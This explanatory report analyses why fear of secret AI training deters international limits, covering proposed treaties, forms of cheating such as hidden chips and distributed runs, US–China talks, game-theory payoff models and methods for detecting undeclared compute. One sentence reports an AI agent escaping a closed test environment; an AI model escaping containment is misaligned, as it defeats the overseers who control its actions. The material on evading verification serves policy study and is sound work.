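# Fear of undetected cheating as an obstacle to international limits on AI

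## What limits on AI are proposed, and what would cheating on them mean?

Under the proposed international limits on artificial intelligence, states would agree not to build AI systems above a certain size or ability. No such limits are in force. Researchers have drafted several versions, mostly because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, proposed limits that AI companies would observe among themselves. Governments have reason to hesitate because a rival could sign, continue in secret and gain a lead that the others could no longer close. How well founded that fear is depends partly on what a limit forbids, because some violations require buildings full of equipment and others require only a few people with an idea.

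### Compute limits and capability limits

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Engineers write a program that adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well. This whole process is called a training run. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference.

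Training and inference both take compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Developers house the chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The length of the run depends on the number and speed of the chips. If one H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a reasonable assumption for training, then 10,000 of them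 perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A thousand need about a month, and 16 need about five years.

A compute limit caps the number of operations a training run may use or the number of chips an actor may operate. Capping operations limits the size of a run, however slowly it proceeds, while capping chips limits its speed and therefore how far a cheater could get before somebody noticed.

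A capability limit caps how capable an AI system may be, regardless of how much compute went into it. It addresses people's worries more directly than a compute limit does, but it is harder to check from outside. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph doesn't show what the model inside can do. To find that out, an inspector needs access to the model and tests that its developer cannot game.

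A fixed limit on compute constrains capabilities less over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ at the start. To keep capabilities from rising, the parties would have to lower the compute limit or also restrict research into algorithms.

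### Three proposals

The strictest of the three proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, which is over that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need some 18 days to reach even the lower threshold, on the assumption above. The agreement would also ban research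 that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Under the MIRI draft, coalition governments would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and establish whether the chips in monitored data centres are training new models or only running old ones. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the hardware, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do part of the work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. In 2025 they estimated that the US led the nearest Chinese company by about six months. If that is right, a country that stopped as agreed while the other continued for half a year could lose its lead.

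*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, is a scenario written as a recommendation. In it, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As readers describe the plan in comments on its announcement, data centres keep growing while governments deliberately suppress progress in algorithms and require research ideas to be public. This differs sharply from MIRI's design. Inspectors would have to check that no laboratory keeps an advance to itself and that no government runs a covert project, meaning AI development that a state hides because the agreement forbids it. One commenter would prefer the reverse, with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and slower but continuing work on algorithms, and guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.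 A violator would have a different activity to hide under each version.

OpenAI proposes a capability limit for companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as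 if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones.

Altman and Brockman did not state where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. At a minimum, a checker would need to run every laboratory's strongest model, including unreleased ones, on text that the model had not seen in training. The checker could not score a model that its owner never presented. The proposal also shows that companies fear being overtaken by one another. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. It points to September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI describes that pause as costly.

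### Forms of cheating

Cheating on limits like these could take four main forms, and a determined state might combine them.

Hidden chips are chips that a state keeps out of the count, whether old ones that nobody registered or new ones diverted from the supply chain. The MIRI draft would counter them with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of sites that another party finds suspicious. All of these methods depend on finding physical things or people who know where they are.

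An owner can misuse declared chips by telling inspectors that the chips are serving customers with an existing model while using them to train a new one. Inspectors already know where these chips are, but to detect the cheating they have to find out what the chips are computing. That brings them much closer to the owner's commercial and military secrets than locating the chips does.

In a distributed run, a developer spreads the training over many sites, each of which may look compliant on its own. MIRI's ceiling would cover such a run because it applies to the total operations, but an inspector who judges each site separately could still miss the violation.

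Forbidden research is the hardest violation to detect. A small team looking for a more efficient way to train models may need little compute, and its product is knowledge, which can be carried on a memory stick or in someone's head. Readers of AI Futures Project's plan disagree about how much this matters. One expects that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case a compute limit could fail even if every chip were accounted for. Another thinks small laboratories are unlikely to get there without massive compute, and estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. On that view, most secret research would require secret use of chips before it was useful, and inspectors can look for chips. Neither reader offers a measurement. A third participant in the debate suggests that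 once the US and Chinese governments both have a very efficient method, each could use it without the other's knowledge, and the agreement would last only if each feared the technology enough to hold back.

Violations also differ in purpose. A laboratory that exceeds a threshold by 5 percent through careless accounting breaks the rule without threatening anyone. Governments worry most about a breakout, which is a violation, secret or open, meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond.

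Guarding against cheating involves monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people often confuse. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing, such as satellite images, power records and inspectors' readings. Verification is judging from that information and other evidence whether the party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation, from a formal complaint to sanctions or stronger measures. A regime can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, inspectors might accurately measure an unexplained load on a power line, but governments might argue for a year over whether it shows a violation, or agree that it does and then do nothing.

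Verification can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm, where evidence appears to show a violation by a party that is complying. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose inspectors treat any data centre as suspect if it draws 5 percent more power than its declared work should need. They will catch more violators, but they will also accuse operators who had a hot summer or a faulty cooling system. If they wait for an excess of 30 percent, the false alarms largely stop, but a careful violator can stay below the threshold. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error, though it usually requires more intrusive access.

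### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit training, chips or capabilities, so neither country has any such limits to cheat on yet.

The United States and China already had some limited common ground on AI. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the potential for serious harm from advanced AI. According to the Oxford report *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, they later signed UN resolutions together, held a round of government talks and agreed to limit the integration of AI into control systems for nuclear weapons. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years. They resumed after President Trump's visit to China in May 2026,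 during which the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited a Chinese commerce ministry briefing.

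Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, which ended on 25 September, made the arrangement more regular. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results: a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has AI. That is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership,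 according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue on 10 November. The United States and China would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and either could alert the other directly to a serious incident. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the plan includes no commitment to slow development. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents, and gives neither a way to look for something the other wants to hide.

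Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise would be hard to verify, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed. Public reports don't make clear whether the round of the dialogue planned for November took place.

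Competition has continued. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few Nvidia H200s, the best chip it may buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. This matters for hidden chips because the MIRI draft relies on a concentrated supply chain to track new hardware, and the more chips China makes itself, the more that tracking would depend on access to Chinese factories. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and the tariff truce among the issues still unsettled between them.

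## Why can the possibility of secret training keep a state from signing?

Suppose the United States and China had drafted an agreement to stop training AI models above some compute limit. Each government would have to decide whether to sign, and then whether to comply, without being sure what the other was doing at undeclared sites. Game theorists analyse such decisions by listing the possible combinations of choices and assigning a number to how much each side values the result of each combination.

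### Four possible outcomes

The numbers below come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of a pause in AI development. They are illustrative, not estimates. In each cell, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China.

| | China restrains | China trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | Both restrain: 2.5, 2.5 | China cheats: 0.6, 3.2 |
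| **US trains in secret** | The US cheats: 3.2, 0.6 | Both race: 1.0, 1.0 |

Both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, which costs more and carries a higher risk of catastrophe. But if China complies, the US gets a payoff of 3.2 by cheating and only 2.5 by complying. If China cheats, the US gets 1.0 by cheating too and 0.6 by complying. The US does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both cheat and each gets 1.0. This is a prisoners' dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because a government certain of its rival's honesty would still gain by cheating. The agreement can hold only if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and answered.

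In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side does best by holding back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this form, because winning it would expose even the winner to war, loss of control of the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 for each side and a mutual race a value of 1. A lone cheater gets 2 and its victim gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two, but their text makes the order clear.) A state that expects the other to hold back therefore does better by holding back too (10 rather than 2), while a state that expects cheating does better by racing (1 rather than 0). A government that doesn't want to cheat may still do so because it fears the other will.

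With these payoffs, if a state believes its rival will show restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 10q on average and cheating is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better once q exceeds one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

Two governments considering a pause are in a prisoner's dilemma if a lone cheater does better than it would under mutual restraint, and in an assurance game if it does worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates where one becomes the other. If a mutual pause is worth zero, winning gains W and an AI catastrophe loses D, the game becomes an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine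 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The relevant chance is the deciding government's own estimate, which may differ from the true risk.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Both accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. Cooperation becomes more stable if the risks are greater, although both may still accelerate.

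In another possible game, the states have no reason to want an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Game theorists call this deadlock. It becomes a dilemma only when a player's unsafe choices add up to a large enough risk of ruin, a little over 13 percent in this experiment. Below that level, neither player wants an agreement, so even perfect verification would not give them a reason to sign one.

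The next table compares the three games from one state's point of view. Only the order within each column matters, since the scales differ.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cheats, the rival restrains | 3.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Both restrain | 2.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains, the rival cheats | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

### Leads that last and leads that erode

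The 11 percent figure depends heavily on how much a state loses if it complies and its rival cheats. In the assurance game above, that state gets 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it would get from an open race. If a successful cheater instead gained permanent dominance, and the victim valued that outcome at −100, a government would need to be about 93 percent confident of its rival's restraint before complying made sense. If the cheater's lead soon eroded, leaving the victim with 0.9, the government would need to be just over 1 percent confident. A lasting lead is also worth more to the cheater. If it raises the cheater's payoff from 2 to more than 10, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma, and complying doesn't make sense however confident a state is of its rival's restraint.

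A government that expects a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance will not be much reassured by inspectors who catch nine covert projects out of ten, because the tenth may give a rival that dominance. If leads erode, the government can miss a violation, notice the results later and catch up.

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive lead. First, the leap in military capability has to be sudden. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep rough parity, and if they see the result coming, they can interfere with the project. Second, the new AI has to defeat existing deterrents, especially a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If AI instead spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the first country to develop it may gain no decisive advantage.

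They assume that both conditions hold, so the small gap between 0 and 1 in their table is surprising. They can defend it only by holding that an open race is nearly as disastrous as losing a secret one. A government that disagrees will demand much more certainty than they think necessary. One of their examples shows how such a government might reason. Suppose the US sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US does not. If the US thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China could control it, building is safer. Restraint would become safer only if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

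A cheater can also overtake its rival without staying ahead. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that has stopped. After that, the follower has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. If the leader resumes as planned after 36 months, the leader reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Cheating is decisive in this case only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to coerce the other side, before the leader recovers. The leader has less time to respond when the two countries have more similar amounts of compute.

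### How much of a head start makes cheating worthwhile?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an added processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. In an appendix they work out when two blocs would stick to an agreement that relied on such chips. They count mutual restraint as 1, and both losing the race and a global catastrophe as 0. Let W now be the value of winning on that scale, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and h the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay as long as

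W × (1 − d) × h < 1.

Secrecy can raise h. If the other side discovers the violation almost at once, it also starts racing, and h stays close to 0.5. A long undetected head start pushes h towards 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for W and 0.1 for d. With those values, cheating is worthwhile only if h is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so the cheater would have to expect to win about three times out of four. They think fast verification could prevent anyone from being so confident.

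The result depends heavily on W. A government that values winning at 2 would cheat once h exceeded 0.56, only slightly better than even odds, unless it also thought catastrophe was more likely. With d at one third, the threshold rises again to 0.75. Governments also have to guess their rivals' values. If Washington suspected that Beijing valued winning at 2 and put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, it would expect Beijing to cheat for almost any head start, and Beijing might suspect the same of Washington.

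The model assumes two equal blocs and an agreement that preserves the present balance of power, removes the major risks, and ends if any cheating is detected. It also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. Allowing for that preference makes racing, and therefore cheating, somewhat more attractive.

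Aarne and Petrie also find that stronger controls can make an agreement less stable. Chips could be built to block forbidden computations automatically. But a state that secretly found a way around the restriction could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still blocked. If the chips only report their computations, the rivals can resume training as soon as they discover the violation. An agreement that relies on reporting would become unstable if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025.

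### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

In the calculations so far, a higher risk of catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the opposite result for the final stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. In Tan's model, the first of two states to deploy AGI wins a prize if it is safe, but both states suffer the same loss if it is unsafe.

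Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 10, second place is worth nothing, and there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is safe. A catastrophe would cost each state 100. Going first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −14. Letting the rival go first is worth −20, because waiting gives no protection from the catastrophe. Both states therefore have reason to rush, even though going first has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region, which in this example runs from 12.5 to 37.5.

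If the catastrophe were ten times worse, going first would be worth −194 and going second −200. The difference would still be 6, and the state would make the same choice, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases and cancels out. The suicide region would grow, however, extending to a prize of 262.5. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

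The example has a third possibility, that neither state deploys, which is worth 0 to each and so better than −14 or −20. Tan leaves it out by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will not stop. If it is included, the suicide region looks much like an assurance game that has gone wrong, since both states would rather wait and each goes ahead only because it expects the other to. The severity of a catastrophe can therefore help sustain an agreement that both governments trust, but it does not restrain a government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway.

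Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would help early on, because a state that knew its rival was years from deployment could wait. Near the end, though, the same information could cause a sprint, because a state that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy whatever it has. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example above, a 40 percent share is enough to close the suicide region, and with equal shares neither state has any reason to go first.

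Tan's conclusions rest on the assumptions that the rivals are equal, that second place is nearly worthless, and that both states see the same chance of a safe result. If each state instead believes its own AI would be safer than the other's, each has an extra reason to go first, and that reason becomes stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

### What the leader and the follower fear

The country that is ahead worries that its rival will use a pause to catch up unnoticed, while the rival worries that the leader will keep training in secret and make its lead permanent. The rival may also worry about what the leader will do with an advantage gained openly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that is about to obtain a decisive strategic advantage and has to convince its rival that it will not use it to violate the rival's sovereignty. If it fails, the rival may start a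 preventive conflict. Counting chips cannot show how the leader will use its advantage, so the rival could still feel threatened by a leader that hides nothing.

The state that is ahead in AI may not want monitoring at all. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers an agreement under which the US and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could continue development. Each side would give up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this bargain is attractive when neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly and when an emergency effort to catch up would be worse than giving up some secrecy. If a lead could become lasting and decisive, the follower may still welcome the warning, but the leader has no incentive to give it. More effective monitoring would make such a leader less willing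 to sign, because it would give the follower more time to respond.

Aarne and Petrie's formula also shows why the leader may hesitate. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race if there is no catastrophe. With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and the agreement only 1, so it would stay out even if it were sure the follower would comply. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if the follower offered concessions worth a little more than 0.08.

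### Fear of cheating or fear of second place?

Commentators disagree about how much of states' present reluctance to sign comes from fear of cheating. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, treats this fear as the central problem. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Washington could lose a strategic advantage if American laboratories slowed down while China continued, and Beijing would have strong reason to defect if it held back its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing. Wagman thinks the two governments could address this without trusting each other or sharing values. They would agree on early signs of danger at which specified development steps must slow or pause, and ensure that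 cheating is likely enough to be detected and has serious enough consequences.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) identify the terms of a deal as the obstacle instead. They argue that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the US must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. Even if China were certain that the US would comply, it could still refuse to freeze the existing gap.

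*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. Suppose the coefficient is 1, the leader's capability is 100 and the follower's is 80. A perfectly verified freeze would fix the follower's security at −20. A follower that expects to catch up has no reason to accept that, unless the shared danger of continuing outweighs the benefit of catching up.

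In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a July 2026 critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, Friedman argues that the problem affects both Washington and Beijing. The plan would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. There may be no terms that both would accept, and in Friedman's view verification cannot create any. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the danger and still prefer less capable AI under their own control to a consortium that exposed their research and limited the Party's power.

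Some reports from China support the emphasis on relative position. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a warning from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a different reason for reluctance, which is that Chinese leaders have had no experience comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis, nine months after which Washington and Moscow signed their first such agreements.

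This is thin evidence for what the Chinese leadership thinks. On the American side, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, which is also a concern about relative position. If verification were perfect, a government held back only by fear of cheating would sign, but one that objected to second place, or expected to win, would still refuse. Judging by what both sides have said in public, perfect verification would probably not be enough to produce a strict limit today.

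The fear of cheating still matters, because a government with little to gain from an agreement can tolerate less doubt about its rival's compliance. In the assurance game above, mutual restraint was worth 10, and a state needed to be about 11 percent confident that its rival would comply. If the terms leave one side in second place, so that restraint is worth only 3 to that side, it needs to be 50 percent confident. If being cheated would also mean permanent dominance by the rival, valued at −100 as before, the same drop in the value of restraint raises the required confidence from 93 to 99 percent. Better terms for the weaker party would therefore also reduce the confidence that inspections must provide, though Washington would have to accept a smaller lead in return.

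## How likely is secret training to be detected?

No government has yet had to look for secret AI training under an international agreement, so every figure for the chance of finding it is an estimate. Some estimates rest on measurements, such as how large a data centre must be before it stands out in satellite images. Others, including most figures for how many chips a state could hide, are guesses.

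*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies four claims that inspectors would have to check. These are that owners have accurately described what their declared chips did, that the work they describe complies with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that no large collection of undeclared chips exists. A violator has to get past only one of these checks and will pick the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of attempts to misuse declared chips but only 50 percent of attempts to use hidden ones, a rational cheater would use hidden chips, and the overall chance of detection would be about 50 percent.

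### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them, and that three firms supply the fast memory they need. Inspectors at these sites could count chips during production and track them to registered data centres. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Inspectors would need the same access to China's own chip factories.

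Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large ones. According to its *Methodology*, it finds candidate sites through news reports and satellite images, then studies permits and company disclosures. Governments could do better by requiring owners to declare their sites. According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project believes about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could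 declare.

Countries can use satellites to search for undeclared sites without the host country's consent, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the outside of the building gives no useful clue. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

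The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it identified every example above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could be well under 10 megawatts, since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than open researchers. But the study did not test deliberate concealment, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider under-investigated. They think governments cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end of that range to be difficult to conceal.

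Even without concealment, satellites could miss a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, far above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 16. More efficient chips will make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, the capacity of a 10-megawatt site would rise from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 41,000 in three years.

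Electricity records provide a partly separate check. A data centre draws a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, so an analyst has to identify the source of each one. That is manageable for the largest sites, as there are only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, by one estimate. It is harder for smaller sites. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which could hold about 100 H100-equivalents, is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads of a similar size. Utilities also have to provide the records, which a government running a covert project might prevent.

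Inspectors can settle much of this doubt by entering a building and counting the chips, but they need a reason to choose that building, and a well-hidden site might never come to their attention. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to stronger methods.

### What does chip smuggling show?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

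Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, both unproven allegations at the time, account for almost nine tenths of these. Epoch AI then lowered the figure for claims that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

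The first method's result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that reporters and authorities have noticed. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80. If all 300,000 chips had reached China, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 3 million at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the 25 percent figure draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because the smuggling estimate depends on an assumed detection rate, a government can't use it to work out its chance of finding diverted chips.

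A treaty would change the conditions in which smugglers work. China is not a party to the American export rules, and reselling restricted chips is legal inside China. American officials cannot inspect Chinese data centres. In June 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still only proposing that foreign owners be required to prove periodically that their chips were outside China. Enforcement also relies heavily on criminal prosecution, which Alperovitch told a US House committee is slow and requires a high standard of proof. Under a treaty with inspections, China would have to register its chips, and possessing an unregistered cluster would itself be a violation.

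On the other hand, smugglers have been easier to find in one respect than a covert project would be, because dealers need customers and journalists could call them and ask what they had for sale. A state hiding chips for its own use would not advertise, and its security services would protect the project. Judging from past smuggling could therefore lead people to either overestimate or underestimate how hard detection would be under a treaty.

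The smuggling does show that an agreement would start with an uncertain inventory. Suppose China declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Based on Epoch AI's range, that declaration could be complete or could leave out 1.3 million, so Washington might think an honest declaration was false. Purchase records and inspections could reduce the uncertainty, although illegal dealers may have kept few reliable records.

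Estimates of how many chips would remain hidden under an agreement are even less certain. A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but adds that nobody knows. Most of these would be chips that states hid before monitoring began. The team member expects inspectors to find nearly all newly made chips and the hidden stock to shrink as old chips fail, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

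A supplement to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before a deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This matches the project's claim, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, that share is 20,000 to 280,000 of them, which falls within MIRI's range. The scenario assumes a much larger stock, and its median estimate for diverted compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The overlap with MIRI's guess is only weak support for either figure, because both groups rely on judgement and much the same public information. The AI Futures Project also says that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially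 uncertain.

### Six layers of verification

Locating chips does not reveal what they are computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself. They designed the layers for activity that uses thousands of AI chips over several months, and smaller projects would be harder to verify.

Three of the layers are technical. Security features inside the chips could produce signed records of the programs and data they process. Network taps, separate devices attached to the equipment, could record a sample of the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals, while inspectors rerun random parts of the declared work on computers they trust to see whether the results match.

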